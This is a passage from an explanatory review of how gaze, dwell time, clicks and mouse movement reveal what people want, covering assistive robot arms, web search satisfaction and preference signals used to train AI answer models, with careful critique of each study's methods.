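where n is the number of possible actions and R_min and R_max are the smallest and largest losses from a wrong one. Suppose there are six actions, two equally likely goals and a loss of 5 for every wrong action. The expected loss is at most 0.16. If a wrong action costs 10, it is at most 0.002. The expected loss falls as mistakes become more serious, because the model makes users exponentially less likely to steer the wrong way.

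The argument fails when the controls prevent users from steering the way they want. A robot gripper can move in three directions and turn in three ways, but a joystick controls at most two of these six movements at once, and the user must switch modes to control the others. While the user is pushing forward, the robot could already be moving sideways and turning the gripper to fit the handle of the cup the user wants. The robot cannot yet tell from the joystick input which cup that is, but the user may have looked at it.

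Aronson and Admoni's software divided gaze into fixations and labeled each one with the nearest item: one of the two cups, a joint of the robot arm or the display that showed the joystick's current mode. A hidden Markov model then turned the sequence of labels into a probability for each cup. Such a model assumes that a person passes through stages that an observer can't see directly, each with its own typical pattern of looks and its own chances of leading to the other stages. The researchers trained the model on recordings of people doing a similar task. For a new sequence, it calculates how likely the looks would be if the left cup were the goal, does the same for the right cup and compares the two:

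P(left cup | looks) = L(left) / (L(left) + L(right))

where L is the likelihood of the looks under each assumption. In a version of the task with three possible goals, the method chose the right one 58% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

The 12 participants worked from home because of the COVID-19 pandemic, each using a laptop with a joystick and an eye tracker while watching live video of the robot in the laboratory. They used the robot to pick up one of two cups four times in each of three conditions. The robot inferred the goal from the joystick alone, from gaze alone, or from both by multiplying the probabilities as in the previous section. Eight of the 12 later said they had not noticed the robot responding to their gaze, so most of the looking was probably natural.

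The probability from the joystick rose gradually during a trial. The probability from gaze usually stayed at 50% until the first recorded look at a cup and then jumped to almost 100%. Of the 47 trials that used both signals, gaze gave a prediction within the first 20 seconds in 21, later in 9 and never in 17. The cutoff was 20 seconds because by then the robot had generally finished the movements that were the same for both cups.

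Trials with an early prediction were shorter than both trials with a late prediction and joystick-only trials, and they required less joystick use than the joystick-only trials. After an early prediction, the robot began to move sideways sooner, while its forward movement was the same as in the other trials. This supports the explanation that early predictions shortened the trials. But the researchers did not control when people looked. Participants who looked at a cup early may have been more decided or more skilled, which would have shortened those trials anyway.

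Across all trials, adding gaze to the joystick did not measurably improve time, effort or ratings. The experiment had 12 participants, so it could have missed a small gain. Frustration in the trials where gaze misled the robot may also have canceled out the benefit in other trials.

With gaze alone, trials took longer and participants gave lower ratings than with either alternative. In 33 of 95 trials, the system recorded no usable look at a goal. Participants may have remembered where the cup was, seen it from the corner of their eye or been busy with the angle of the gripper.

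### How a wrong prediction confirms itself

A missing look only left the user without help for part of the task. A look at the wrong cup was more harmful, because the robot's response to it produced more looks of the same kind:

1. A user who wants the right cup glances at the left one, or the eye tracker records a look in the wrong place.
2. The software infers that the left cup is the goal, and the arm moves toward it.
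3. The user tries to steer away. To avoid a collision, they watch the gripper and the left cup.
4. The software treats these looks as more evidence for the left cup, and the arm keeps moving toward it.

When the software inferred the goal from gaze alone, even pushing the joystick as far as possible toward the right cup did not correct a wrong prediction. One participant compared the experience to "trying to hold onto a slimy eel". Some participants gave up and took the cup the robot was heading for. If a log recorded only which cup the person picked up, those trials would look like correct predictions.

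Suppose the software assumes that a look at the left cup is four times as likely if the user wants that cup. One stray glance raises the probability that the user wants it from 50% to 80%, and two more looks raise the odds to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64:1, or about 98%. But once the robot's arm is heading for the left cup, users watch that cup whether they want it or not, and the software's model of gaze doesn't include this confound. The last two looks came after the arm started moving, so their true likelihood ratio is about 1, and the probability should have stayed at 80%.

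Aronson and Admoni suggest using gaze only for the first prediction and ignoring it as soon as joystick input starts to distinguish between the goals. This would break the loop at the fourth step. A model could also account for the robot's movement when interpreting a look, but that requires knowing how people look at things they are trying to avoid.

### Letting a vision-language model interpret the looks

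Vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, can use knowledge about objects that a hidden Markov model lacks. *Intent at a Glance* (Tay, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents GAMMA, a system that uses such a model to work out what a person wants a robot arm to do. The user wears smart glasses and looks at, say, a plant and then a tray. GAMMA marks the two places as numbered dots on a picture from the robot's camera. The model identifies the objects near the dots and infers that the user wants the plant on the tray. It can also infer steps the user hasn't indicated. If someone looks at a glass of milk and then at a microwave, the model can work out that the robot has to open the microwave before it picks up the milk.

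The best of the five models tested, a version of Google's Gemini Pro, inferred the right intent in 94% of 30 scenes that the researchers staged in the laboratory. The researchers also asked the models to choose the right instruction from ten for each of 45 scenes from robot recordings made in varied surroundings, and the best score was 73%. They added the gaze points to these varied scenes themselves, so the 73% does not reflect tracking errors or stray looks. But the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

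Six students then used GAMMA for four tasks and compared it with a panel of on-screen buttons. Looking at a button moved the arm in one direction, and looking away stopped it. GAMMA took less than half as much user time and required less mental effort, yet four of the six preferred the panel, mainly because it gave them more direct control. GAMMA's grasps were unreliable even when it had inferred the right intent, and after a failure users had to start again, whereas with the panel they could correct the arm as it moved. The preference may reflect GAMMA's failures as much as a general wish for control.

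GAMMA counts a look only if it lasts at least two seconds. People rarely look at one spot for that long by accident, so such a look is closer to pointing with the eyes than to natural gaze.

*Gaze2Act* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses gaze for pointing, but solves the Midas touch problem differently. When the user looks at an object and says a keyword, the system records where they are looking, finds the same object in the robot's view and tracks it, so the user can then look elsewhere. The user specifies the task in speech or writing and the object by gaze. Gaze helps when there are several similar cups on a table, or when it matters whether the robot takes a hammer by the handle or the head.

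The researchers tested Gaze2Act on a humanoid robot with 50 trials for each of 15 tasks. In tasks that required choosing a whole object, the robot selected the intended one in 93% of trials and completed the task in 89%. The best alternative, which found the object from a detailed verbal description, reached 68% and 46%. For parts of objects, Gaze2Act selected the right part in 80% of trials and completed the task in 72%. When the user changed their mind after the robot had started to move, Gaze2Act succeeded in only 14 of 30 trials, compared with 4 and 5 for two systems that relied on language.

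These results show that people can indicate an object precisely by looking at it deliberately. They are weaker evidence about natural gaze. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that their system assumes people are looking at what they want, although people can also let their gaze drift or look around to explore.

### Differences between people

Average accuracy can hide large differences between users. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the Pepper robot showed pages of information on its tablet and moved to the next page when the reader looked up at its face. The participants did not know that their gaze turned the pages, which raises a question of consent discussed in a later section. The system detected 77.6% of page turns on average, but the median participant's success rate was 92%. Four of the 17 participants were below 50%. For one of them, reflections from glasses and sunlight disrupted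 the tracking. The other three rarely looked at the robot's face when they finished a page, so better tracking would not have helped. One of GAMMA's six users also differed from the rest by often looking at the robot itself, perhaps to monitor it.

Some differences are physical. Fischer-Janzen and colleagues list fatigue, drooping eyelids, neurological conditions and strabismus, in which the eyes point in different directions. If a user has strabismus, a tracker that averages the directions of both eyes may report a place that neither eye is looking at. Calibration corrects a constant error, but not one that grows during the day as the user gets tired.

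Autism and culture could matter most for systems that rely on looks at a face. Many autistic people make less eye contact than others, and what counts as polite eye contact varies between cultures. A robot that waits for a person to look up at it could mistake someone who has finished reading for someone who is still reading. Three participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues seldom looked up, which illustrates the problem, but the study was too small to show how often this would happen. Looks at objects may vary less, since everyone needs to see where a handle is, but this is a guess that needs testing.

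Practice also changes where people look. Aronson and Admoni point out that people who repeat a task can often complete it without looking at the goal. Gaze may therefore become less informative for the tasks an assistive robot would help with every day, such as fetching the same cup from the same shelf. A model trained on people's first attempts could work well in a short experiment but less well after a month at home.

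The people who might benefit most from these robots rarely take part in the experiments. The smoothie study, the two-cup study and the GAMMA study did not test people with severe motor disabilities. Fischer-Janzen and colleagues included 14 people with such disabilities in an online survey, along with 9 relatives or friends and 11 medical professionals. The respondents watched a video of a person controlling a robot arm by looking at objects. Half of the 34 said that they, or the person they cared for, could use such a system. Three said they could not, and the other 14 gave no answer. This is encouraging, but the respondents had not tried the system. The participants who did try it had the worst results with the piece of food, which they looked down at by moving only their eyes. Someone who can't move their head has to look down this way.

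Disabled users may also weigh help against control differently. Tay and colleagues note that people without substantial mobility impairments often prefer to keep more control, so someone with little arm movement may not make the same choice as the four students who chose the slower panel.

### Which object, and whether to act

Natural gaze can be strong evidence of which object a person is about to choose. Suppose 16 ingredients remain on the sandwich table and each is equally likely to be next, so the odds for any one are 1:15. The last ingredient the customer looked at was the one they chose next 65% of the time, or odds of about 1.9:1. The look therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 28, compared with 2 for the long look in the shop.

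But that customer was certain to ask for something. The two-cup experiment likewise guaranteed that the person wanted one of the cups, and GAMMA's users had a task to complete. None of these studies measured how well gaze predicts whether a person wants anything. Whether a long look shows liking is a separate question.

At home, most looks are not requests. Suppose someone looks at their cup 50 times a day and wants a robot to bring it for two of those looks. A robot that fetched the cup at every look would be wrong 48 times. To be right more often than not, it would need other evidence with a likelihood ratio above 24. A spoken request such as "pass me that" could easily provide that evidence, and gaze could then show the robot which object the person meant.

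## Dwell time and what it says about interest

Few people wear eye trackers, but almost any website or app can record dwell time, which is how long someone stays on a page, a video or an answer. A long dwell time can indicate interest, since people don't usually spend minutes on something that bores them, but it can also mean that they are confused or have left the page open while doing something else.

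### What the clock measures

Dwell time can mean several different measurements, which go wrong in different ways:

| Measure | How software records it | What inflates it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time | An eye tracker adds up the time the eyes spend on the text | Staring at the text while thinking of something else |
| Display time | A browser notes when a page opens and closes. A server can only note the gap between two requests | A tab left open or a phone put down. For a server, also anything the person does on other sites |
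| Watch time | The player counts the seconds of video it plays | Autoplay in an empty room |
| Session length | The software takes the time from the first action to the last | Interruptions and repeated failed attempts |

Papers often use "reading time" for what is really display time.

Even the display time of a single visit depends on where it is measured. *Comparing Client and Server Dwell Time Estimates for Click-Level Satisfaction Prediction* (Kim, Hassan and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a search for "Garfield". The search engine recorded 145 seconds between the click on a result and the person's next action on the results page, but the browser recorded only 40 seconds on the clicked page. The person may have spent the rest of the time on other pages about Garfield, or on email.

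The browser measures time on a page more precisely than the search engine does, but its figure was worse evidence of satisfaction. Kim and colleagues took 3,204 clicks, half of which hired assessors had judged satisfying for the searcher, and trained classifiers to tell the two halves apart. Classifiers using the browser's figure were right 51% of the time, which is about chance, while those using the search engine's cruder figure were right 57% of the time. The best single measure, at 60%, was the total time spent on the page and on everything the person reached by following links from it. People leave many useful pages within seconds because they have found the right link. They spent an average of 72 seconds on satisfying pages and 68 on unsatisfying ones, but with the linked pages included, the averages were 287 and 155 seconds.

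### Interesting articles and useful pages

The case for dwell time began with *Information Filtering Based on User Behavior Analysis and Best Match Text Retrieval* (Morita and Shinoda, 1994), a study of newsgroup readers. Spending a long time on an article was fairly good evidence that a reader was interested in it, but spending little time was poor evidence that they weren't.

In *Implicit Interest Indicators* (2001), Claypool, Le and colleagues extended the idea to the web. They built a browser that asked for a rating whenever the user left a page, and more than 80 people used it to view over 2,500 pages. The median time on a page rose steadily with the rating, from 13.4 seconds for the least interesting pages to 26.8 for the most interesting. Time spent scrolling rose too, but the number of mouse clicks did not.

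Dwell time is less impressive as a predictor of interest. In a talk on *Curious Browsers*, Brown and Claypool put the accuracy of time and of scrolling at about 70% each. But they counted a prediction as wrong only if it missed the rating by more than two points on a five-point scale, so guessing 3 every time would have scored 100%. In their second experiment, with about 80 people and 1,000 pages, time on the page was not a significant predictor.

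For *Display Time as Implicit Feedback* (2004), Kelly and Belkin gave seven PhD students laptops with logging software to use for their own work for 14 weeks. Each week the students sorted the pages they had viewed by task, from writing a dissertation to buying a mandolin, and rated how useful each page had been. Display time was related to usefulness for only one student. For five students it varied with the task. One kept news pages open longer than shopping pages.

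The students' laptops also sent their web traffic through a server that kept its own log. For the 2,776 pages recorded by both the laptop and the server, the two sets of display times had a correlation of only 0.013, so a researcher with only the server's log would have had almost no information about how long each page was displayed.

Seven students are too few to show that display time is useless. They also rated most pages as useful (their averages ranged from 4.6 to 6.1 out of 7), which left few bad pages for comparison. But display time failed as a signal for six of the seven, so it is unreliable without more information about the person and the task.

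The difference between the studies probably comes from what people were doing. Someone browsing a newsgroup has no reason to stay with an article except interest, while someone with a task stays until they have what they need, and how long that takes depends mostly on the task and the page.

### The 30-second cutoff

*Evaluating Implicit Measures to Improve Web Search* (Fox, Karnawat and colleagues, 2005) used a browser add-on to ask people how satisfied they were as they searched, and found that satisfaction was associated with dwell time. Later researchers based a simple convention on this work, counting a click as satisfied if the person stays for at least 30 seconds.

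*Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction* (Kim et al., 2014) gives two examples that the rule gets wrong. Assessors judged a click from a search for what to serve with chicken parm satisfied, although it lasted only 19 seconds. They judged a click on a difficult page about abdominal aortic aneurysms dissatisfied, although it lasted 55 seconds.

Dwell time alone is weak evidence of satisfaction, even when software chooses the cutoffs. A classifier that used only the search engine's dwell time labeled 52% of the satisfied clicks as satisfied, but also 38% of the dissatisfied ones. That is a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. Before the researchers balanced their data, 83% of clicks were satisfied, so a positive result would raise the probability of satisfaction to only 87%.

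Kim and colleagues therefore compared each stay with what is normal for that kind of page. They grouped clicks by features such as topic, type of query and reading level. For each group they fitted one curve to the dwell times of satisfied clicks and another to those of dissatisfied clicks. (They used gamma distributions, a standard choice for waiting times.) The evidence from a new click is then

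likelihood ratio = p(time | satisfied, this kind of page) / p(time | dissatisfied, this kind of page)

A dwell time of 55 seconds can suggest interest when the page is a recipe but a lack of interest when it is a medical article. For clicks that belonged to no group, the software estimated the curves from page features such as length and layout.

On the easiest pages, a click had more likely than not satisfied the searcher once the visit lasted about 160 seconds. On the most difficult pages, it took more than 200 seconds. These figures are far above the 30-second threshold, but they shouldn't replace it. To get enough data for the curves, the researchers assumed that a click was satisfying if the person didn't rephrase the search afterward, and they measured dwell time up to the next click or query. Someone who found the answer at once and searched for something unrelated ten minutes later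 would be recorded as having stayed for ten minutes. Part of the difference between the curves therefore comes from the method.

The more reliable test used clicks that assessors had labeled. A model using features of the query and page, but not dwell time, predicted satisfaction with 74% accuracy. Adding raw dwell time made no significant difference, but adding its comparison with the curves raised accuracy to 81%. This suggests that dwell time is informative mainly when compared with what is normal for the page. However, some of the gain may have come from the page's length and layout, which helped to estimate the curves but were not in the 74% model. The assessors also had to guess whether the searchers were satisfied.

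Adjusting the dwell-time cutoff for the task seems safer than adjusting it for the person. White and Kelly (2006) tried setting the cutoff by task, by user and by both. Setting it by task improved search results, while setting it by user made them worse. However, *Personalized Models of Search Satisfaction* reports that in the logs of a large search engine, models fitted to individual searchers or groups of similar ones predicted satisfaction better than one model for everyone. A personal model may need more data, or more kinds of behavior, than a single cutoff can use.

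### Absorbed or confused, bored or finished

Website designers disagree about whether long visits are good. *Efficiently Engaging* says that many treat a short time on a task as a sign of efficient design, while sites that depend on advertising treat a long time as success. Each view suits some activities. Ten minutes on a magazine article probably means the reader enjoyed it, while ten minutes on a change-of-address form probably means the form is bad. Video platforms went further and trained their recommenders to increase watch time, which a later section discusses.

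A second signal can often distinguish between the two explanations, and after a short visit the most informative one is what the person does next. If they go back to the results and open another page, or rephrase the search, the first page probably failed. If they stop searching, the page may have answered the question at once, or they may have given up. Fox and colleagues found that the best predictions for individual pages combined dwell time with clicks and the way the person left the page.

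Long visits are harder to interpret. A confused reader might scroll back and forth, look up a term or rephrase the question. An absorbed reader is more likely to move steadily toward the end or save the page. But careful readers also reread passages, and people also save pages they found too difficult to finish.

### Position bias

Position bias is the tendency to look at and click what comes first, whatever its quality. Granka, Joachims and Gay (2004) tracked people's eyes during 397 Google queries and found that they took an average of 7.8 seconds to choose a result. That is too little time to read ten summaries carefully, so the lower ones often get no attention.

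Attention only partly explains why people click the first search result. In the experiments behind *Evaluating Accuracy of Implicit Feedback in Web Search* (2007), the researchers swapped Google's first two results for some searches without telling the participants. People still favored the top position, even when its result was the less relevant of the two, apparently because they trusted the search engine to put the best result first. A click on the first result is therefore weak evidence of interest, like a long look at the brightly lit item in the shop example.

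The remedy is to compare a clicked result with the results above it that the person skipped. Suppose someone clicks only on the third result. People mostly read from the top down, so this person probably saw the first two summaries and passed them over. The system therefore treats the third result as better than either of the first two. It doesn't compare the third with the fourth, which the person may not have seen. Preferences inferred this way agreed with human judges' ratings roughly 80% of the time.

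Every comparison the rule produces favors a lower result over a higher one, and a click on the top result produces no comparison. A system trained only on these comparisons could fit them perfectly by reversing the ranking. Search engines can avoid this by sometimes swapping neighboring results at random, so that each appears above the other equally often.

People click on a search result based on its summary, before they have seen the page. If someone clicks on an attractive summary but returns after three seconds, the short visit suggests that the page didn't interest them, so clicks and dwell time are more useful together.

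Position also affects dwell time on AI answers. When an assistant shows two answers side by side, people may read the left one first and then skim the right one for differences, because they already know most of its content. The left answer then gets more time even if the two are equally good. Developers can randomize the sides so that position favors neither answer on average, but this doesn't remove the effect from a single comparison.

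### Correcting for the length of an answer

Chat assistants get few clicks, so their developers have more reason to use dwell time. The main confound is answer length. At four words a second, a 400-word answer takes 100 seconds to read and a 100-word answer takes 25. Assistants also often display an answer word by word as the model writes it, so a slow model adds to the recorded time. The next section covers attempts to predict which of two answers a person prefers from how they read them.

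Suppose that someone spends 60 seconds on the 400-word answer and 30 seconds on the 100-word one. The simplest correction is to divide by length:

seconds per 100 words = 100 × time / number of words

The person spent more total time on the long answer, but only 15 seconds per 100 words, compared with 30 for the short one. They had time to read all of the short answer but not all of the long one.

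Simple division is unfair to long answers, however, because it takes a few seconds to get oriented in any answer, however short. A better method is to estimate how long people normally take and compare the actual time with that. If getting oriented takes 5 seconds and each word takes a quarter of a second, then

expected time = 5 + 0.25 × number of words

This gives an expected reading time of 105 seconds for the long answer and 30 for the short one. The person spent 57% of the expected time on the long answer and exactly the expected time on the short one. By this better estimate, the short answer got an ordinary reading, although dividing time by length made it look unusually absorbing. Developers could fit the two constants to their own logs, preferably with separate values for prose, code and tables, since people read these at different speeds.

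Any correction for length also discards information. If the first paragraph of a long answer settles the question, the person may read 50 words and leave satisfied, and the corrected time will look as if they rejected the answer. Some people also want detail, so correcting for length removes part of their preference. Without a correction, though, padded answers score higher. Deciding how much to correct requires asking people to judge answers that differ in length but are otherwise about equally good, because timing data alone can't determine it.

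Companies already use these measures to evaluate assistants. *SkillChain* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an Alibaba shopping assistant that answers questions about photos. The researchers revised the written instructions it follows for each type of request and compared the new version with the old one for a week, with about 80,000 daily users in the test group. Average dwell time rose by 2.85 seconds. The share of sessions in which the user scrolled to the end of the answer rose by 5 percentage points, and the share of users who came back within seven days rose by 1.6 points.

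The extra 2.85 seconds are weak evidence of a better answer, because Hu and colleagues don't report whether the answers became longer. In their offline tests, the new version showed slightly more product cards per answer (3.6 instead of 3.3), and looking at another card takes a few seconds. Longer answers would not easily explain the rise in scrolling to the end, since people are usually less likely to finish a longer text.

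The return rate is the most persuasive of the three figures because a longer answer doesn't automatically increase it. Some people come back to a shopping assistant only because it is in an app they open every day, but that was true of both groups, so it can't explain the difference. Others come back because they didn't find what they wanted the first time, and they raise the return rate just as satisfied users do.

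## Gaze and mouse movement as signs of which AI answer a person prefers

Gaze and mouse position can show details that total reading time leaves out: how far down an answer someone got, where they slowed and what they went back to. Chang and colleagues tested whether these details reveal which of two AI answers a person prefers, and whether training a model on them improves it.

### Reading two answers side by side

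The researchers recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In each task, the worker picked a topic they wanted to learn about and spent at least 90 seconds asking at least three questions. In 695 of the 1,336 tasks, two models answered side by side, and the worker had to choose the better answer before asking the next question. In the other 641, one model answered, and the worker rated each answer and compared it with the previous one. The researchers removed workers who wrote weak summaries of their conversations, which left 59 workers.

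Ten times a second, the website recorded the mouse position and used the worker's webcam to estimate where they were looking. Webcam estimates are rough, so the site showed the answers in large, widely spaced type.

On average, workers concentrated on the early part of an answer. They reached the end of short answers quickly and then reread them, but moved slowly through long ones. Individuals varied widely. Some read steadily to the end, some stopped partway and went back to earlier text, and some barely read the answer at all. Mouse position closely matched gaze only in medium and long answers, where workers had to move the pointer into the text box to scroll. Much of the information in mouse movement therefore probably comes from scrolling.

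### How well the signals predicted the choice

Chang and colleagues predicted the preferred answer with a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. Each tree sorts examples with a series of simple tests, such as whether the worker got past a certain point in the left answer. The inputs were the lengths of the question and answers, the time the eyes and mouse spent on each answer, the farthest character they reached, and their average position in each of 20 slices of time. The inputs did not include the words themselves. The farther a worker read in an answer, the more likely they were to prefer it, although this effect leveled off for people who had read very little or nearly everything.

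The researchers compared the forest with models that judged the answers from their text, then used each method's predictions to train other models:

| Source of the preference | Agreement with workers' choices | Gain after training (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the answers | 55% | 0.12 |
| Mouse and gaze | 64% | 0.19 |
| Mouse without gaze | 63% | 0.35 |
| Gaze without mouse | 61% | 0.11 |
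| Workers' stated choices | (the standard) | 0.11 |

The 64% accuracy is probably too high. To simplify the forest, the researchers trained it on all the data and kept the 50 features it relied on most. They then tested the smaller version by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on four-fifths of the data and tests it on the rest. The test pairs had therefore already helped to choose the features. When there are many features, some match the preferences in a particular set of pairs by chance, and selecting them using those same pairs inflates the measured accuracy. With all the features, accuracy was 61%. Removing useless features can also bring a real improvement, so accuracy on new data from the same workers may lie between the two figures.

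With a sample of 695 pairs, the 61% accuracy has a margin of error of about 3.6 percentage points. That assumes the pairs are independent, which they aren't, because 27 workers completed 80% of the tasks. Chang and colleagues also don't mention excluding a worker's other pairs from the training data when they tested the forest on that worker, so accuracy for a new user could be lower. Adding gaze to the mouse data raised accuracy by only 1.5 points, or about ten pairs.

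An accuracy of 64% on an evenly balanced pair corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, and 61% to about 1.6. Both are a little weaker than the long look in the shop. They are still stronger than the text, at 1.2, partly because these preferences were hard to predict from the text. The workers knew little about their topics, and the answers seldom contained obvious errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the workers' choices only 53% of the time.

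The results were worse when workers saw one answer at a time, as users of most assistants do. The same kinds of features explained only about 5% of the variation in workers' ratings of single answers on a scale from 1 to 5. Chang and colleagues point out that some workers rate everything higher than others do, and that workers rarely changed their rating within a session. The forest did better at predicting whether a worker preferred the current answer to the previous one (63% in a balanced sample of 248), but the two answers were to different questions.

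The workers also knew they had to compare two answers, which gave them a reason to look at both, whereas someone at home can stop at the first one that helps. The 90-second minimum ruled out quick visits. Because the rating questions sat just below the answers, some mouse movements may have reflected a worker's preference because the worker was already moving to record it. The researchers tried to exclude this period from some features, but other features covered the whole session.

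### Training on the predictions

In the training experiment, Chang and colleagues first trained eight small models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, to imitate the answers in the dataset. They then applied direct preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to produce the preferred answer in each pair and less likely to produce the other. They used the random forest's predictions to label the preferred answers. Another language model, GPT-4.1 mini, scored the answers each model gave to 300 new questions before and after this second step.

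Training the models on preferences predicted from mouse data, without gaze data, raised their average score by 0.35 points out of 10. All eight models improved, by 0.17 to 0.68 points. The trained models won 54% of comparisons with their earlier versions and lost 42%. Their answers also became about 11% shorter, although training on scrolling behavior might be expected to favor long answers, a risk discussed in a later section.

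Adding gaze made the predictions slightly more accurate but reduced the training gain to 0.19. Chang and colleagues suggest that the version with gaze learned noise from the webcam data. The difference between the two gains could also be due to chance, since it is only about twice its standard error. The paper's abstract reports the 64% accuracy and the near-tripling of the training gain together, although they come from different versions of the forest.

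The workers' own choices produced a gain of only 0.11, although the forest was trained to predict those choices. The comparison was unequal because the training method gave more weight to pairs on which the forest was confident, and the workers' choices came with no measure of confidence. The result therefore does not show that implicit signals are better evidence of what people want than asking them.

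Pairs of crowd workers checked these results for only one of the eight models, using its answers to 30 questions. They rated the version trained on mouse and gaze data 0.38 points higher than the same model before that training. For the version trained on text-based predictions, the paper gives a change of −0.41 in one place and −0.05 in another. Either way, people favored the version trained on mouse and gaze data. The language-model judge favored neither, since the paper lists a gain of 0.47 for both versions on the same questions. People did not rate the version trained without gaze data, which had the best result.

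Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their reward model can score an answer only after a person has read it, whereas an ordinary reward model can score answers nobody has read. Theirs is therefore better suited to labeling answers that people have already read than to scoring millions of answers during training.

### Gaze that a model predicts

One way around this limit is to predict the gaze as well. *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) presented GazeReward, a reward model that receives an answer together with an estimate of how people's eyes would move over it. The estimates come from separate models, not from tracking anyone's eyes on the answers. These models were trained on recordings of people reading ordinary English texts, and they predict measures such as how long a reader would look at each word.

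Adding predicted gaze made the reward models better at choosing the answer people preferred. The researchers trained these models from three base models on two public collections of human preferences. On the first collection, the best versions with predicted gaze chose the preferred answer 70–72% of the time, compared with about 66% without it. On the second, accuracy rose from 53–55% to 59–62%. The paper reports gains of over 10%, but these are relative, and the largest was about 9 percentage points. On a separate benchmark, one model improved from 41% to 60%, though almost half of that gain only brought it up to chance.

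These results say nothing about whether gaze reveals a user's preference. Predicted gaze is calculated from the text, so anyone who already has the text learns nothing new from it:

P(prefers A | text, predicted gaze) = P(prefers A | text)

Predicted gaze is the same for a person who likes an answer and a person who dislikes it. The predictions can still make a reward model more accurate, because a model trained on a few thousand examples doesn't extract everything from the text. They may help the model identify rare words or difficult sentences. A good test would be to give the reward model another measure of difficulty, such as word frequency. If that improved accuracy as much, the benefit would have little to do with gaze itself.

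Recorded gaze can differ between two people reading the same text, but collecting it requires human participants. In *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), 24 people in a laboratory each read and rated pairs of AI answers, one answer at a time, then chose between the two. The answers averaged 58 words. Readers spent more time per word on the rejected answers, and their eyes stopped on them more often. The rejected answers were also shorter than the chosen ones.

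This result is compatible with Chang and colleagues' finding that people spend more time on the answer they like, because the crowd workers' time covered a whole answer and the laboratory figure is per word. A reader may get farther through a good answer while putting less effort into each sentence. But a system that treated slow reading as a sign of interest would get the laboratory result backward.

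The difference per word was small. If it is roughly normally distributed, readers were slower on the rejected answer in about 58% of pairs. A more basic problem is that the labels "chosen" and "rejected" came from the original annotators, not from the people whose eyes were tracked. The comparison therefore shows how people read answers that others had disliked, and those answers may just have been harder to read.

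When the researchers repeated the analysis with predicted gaze, the difference in reading time shrank by roughly 40%, and the difference in the number of fixations was no longer significant. Some of the recorded pattern therefore comes from the text. The rest could reflect readers' reactions, or features of the text that the gaze predictor missed.

### The last look before a choice

Images avoid some of these problems because people can compare them at a glance. In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026), 30 people each saw 60 pairs of AI-generated images, pressed a key to choose the better image in each pair and said how confident they were. The researchers used a laboratory eye tracker and tested their classifiers on participants who were not in the training data, a stricter test than the one on the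 crowd workers.

People chose the image they looked at last in 76% of cases, a likelihood ratio of about 3.2. Adding 22 other gaze measures didn't improve the accuracy of predictions. Those measures alone predicted the choice correctly 68% of the time.

Participants took 11 seconds on average to choose. They divided their gaze about evenly between the images until roughly the last second, when it shifted toward the image they were about to pick. Psychologists call this shift the gaze cascade. When participants pressed the key, about 80% of looks were at the image they chose.

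Papadopoulos and colleagues argue that signs of preference build up throughout the trial, because participants spent more total time looking at the chosen image (2.30 seconds, against 2.13 for the other). But these totals include the last second. If a person looks only at the images during that second, and the share of looks at the chosen one rises steadily from 50% to 80%, the chosen image gets 0.30 seconds more than the other. Even if the person spends part of that second on the written prompt, this late rise could account for most of the 0.17-second difference.

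A signal that appears a second before a key press adds little if the system will record the key press anyway. The signal would be more useful when people make no explicit choice, but then there is no key press to show which moment to examine. For example, the last answer someone looked at before closing a window may be the one they preferred, or it may just have been nearest the close button.

The gaze cascade was also about as steep for low-confidence choices as for confident ones, so it doesn't show how strongly people preferred the image. Switching back and forth between the images was more informative, distinguishing confident choices from the rest with 66% accuracy, compared with 55% for always guessing "not confident". People with low confidence also made more switches per second, so longer deliberation doesn't fully explain the difference.

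The gaze cascade may show which item fits the task rather than which one a person likes. Several studies found it in tasks unrelated to preference, and *The effect of order of dwells on the first dwell gaze bias* cites an experiment in which people looked more at the item they picked even when told to choose one they did not want. Someone looking for the worse of two AI answers to complain about might therefore show the same pattern as someone choosing the better one.

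The final look may come after the decision, since a person can keep looking at the option they have chosen while their finger moves to the key. Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen (2026), in *Behavioral Signatures of Post-Decisional Attention in Preferential Choice*, reanalyzed an experiment on food choices and found that this could explain both the gaze cascade and the link between the last look and the choice. It did not fully explain why people choose what they have looked at longer overall, so some of the looking probably happens while they are still deciding.

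### Whether looking causes liking

Shimojo, Simion and colleagues (2003), who named the cascade, thought it helped to create the preference. In *Gaze bias both reflects and influences preference*, they asked people which of two faces was more attractive. They proposed a feedback loop in which people look more at what they like, and looking makes them like it more. To test this, they made people shift their gaze toward one face for longer than the other. According to *Eye Movements in Risky Choice*, this moved preferences toward that face by about 10%, while longer viewing without eye movements had no effect.

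If looking at an answer makes people like it more, a gaze signal partly measures the layout of the screen, because people would look more at an answer in the favored position and then come to prefer it.

A common model of choice shows when this could matter. In the attentional drift-diffusion model, a person gradually accumulates evidence for one option or the other and chooses when the total reaches a threshold. The option they are not looking at counts for less:

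change while looking left = d × (value of left − θ × value of right) + noise

change while looking right = d × (θ × value of left − value of right) + noise

Positive changes favor the left option. The constant d sets how fast the evidence changes, and θ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the option the person isn't looking at. If θ is 0.5 and both options are worth 0.5, the evidence moves toward whichever one the person is looking at. If the options are instead worth 0.8 and 0.2, it moves toward the better one even while the person looks at the worse one, because 0.2 is less than half of 0.8. Gaze can therefore change the outcome of a close decision but rarely reverses a clear preference.

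The model is disputed. If attention multiplies value in this way, the last look should predict the choice better when both options are attractive. Zylberberg and colleagues, one of whom helped develop the model, found no sign of this in the food data. Mullett and Stewart also showed, in *Implications of Visual Attention Phenomena for Models of Preferential Choice*, that evidence-accumulation models can produce the late shift in gaze without the feedback loop.

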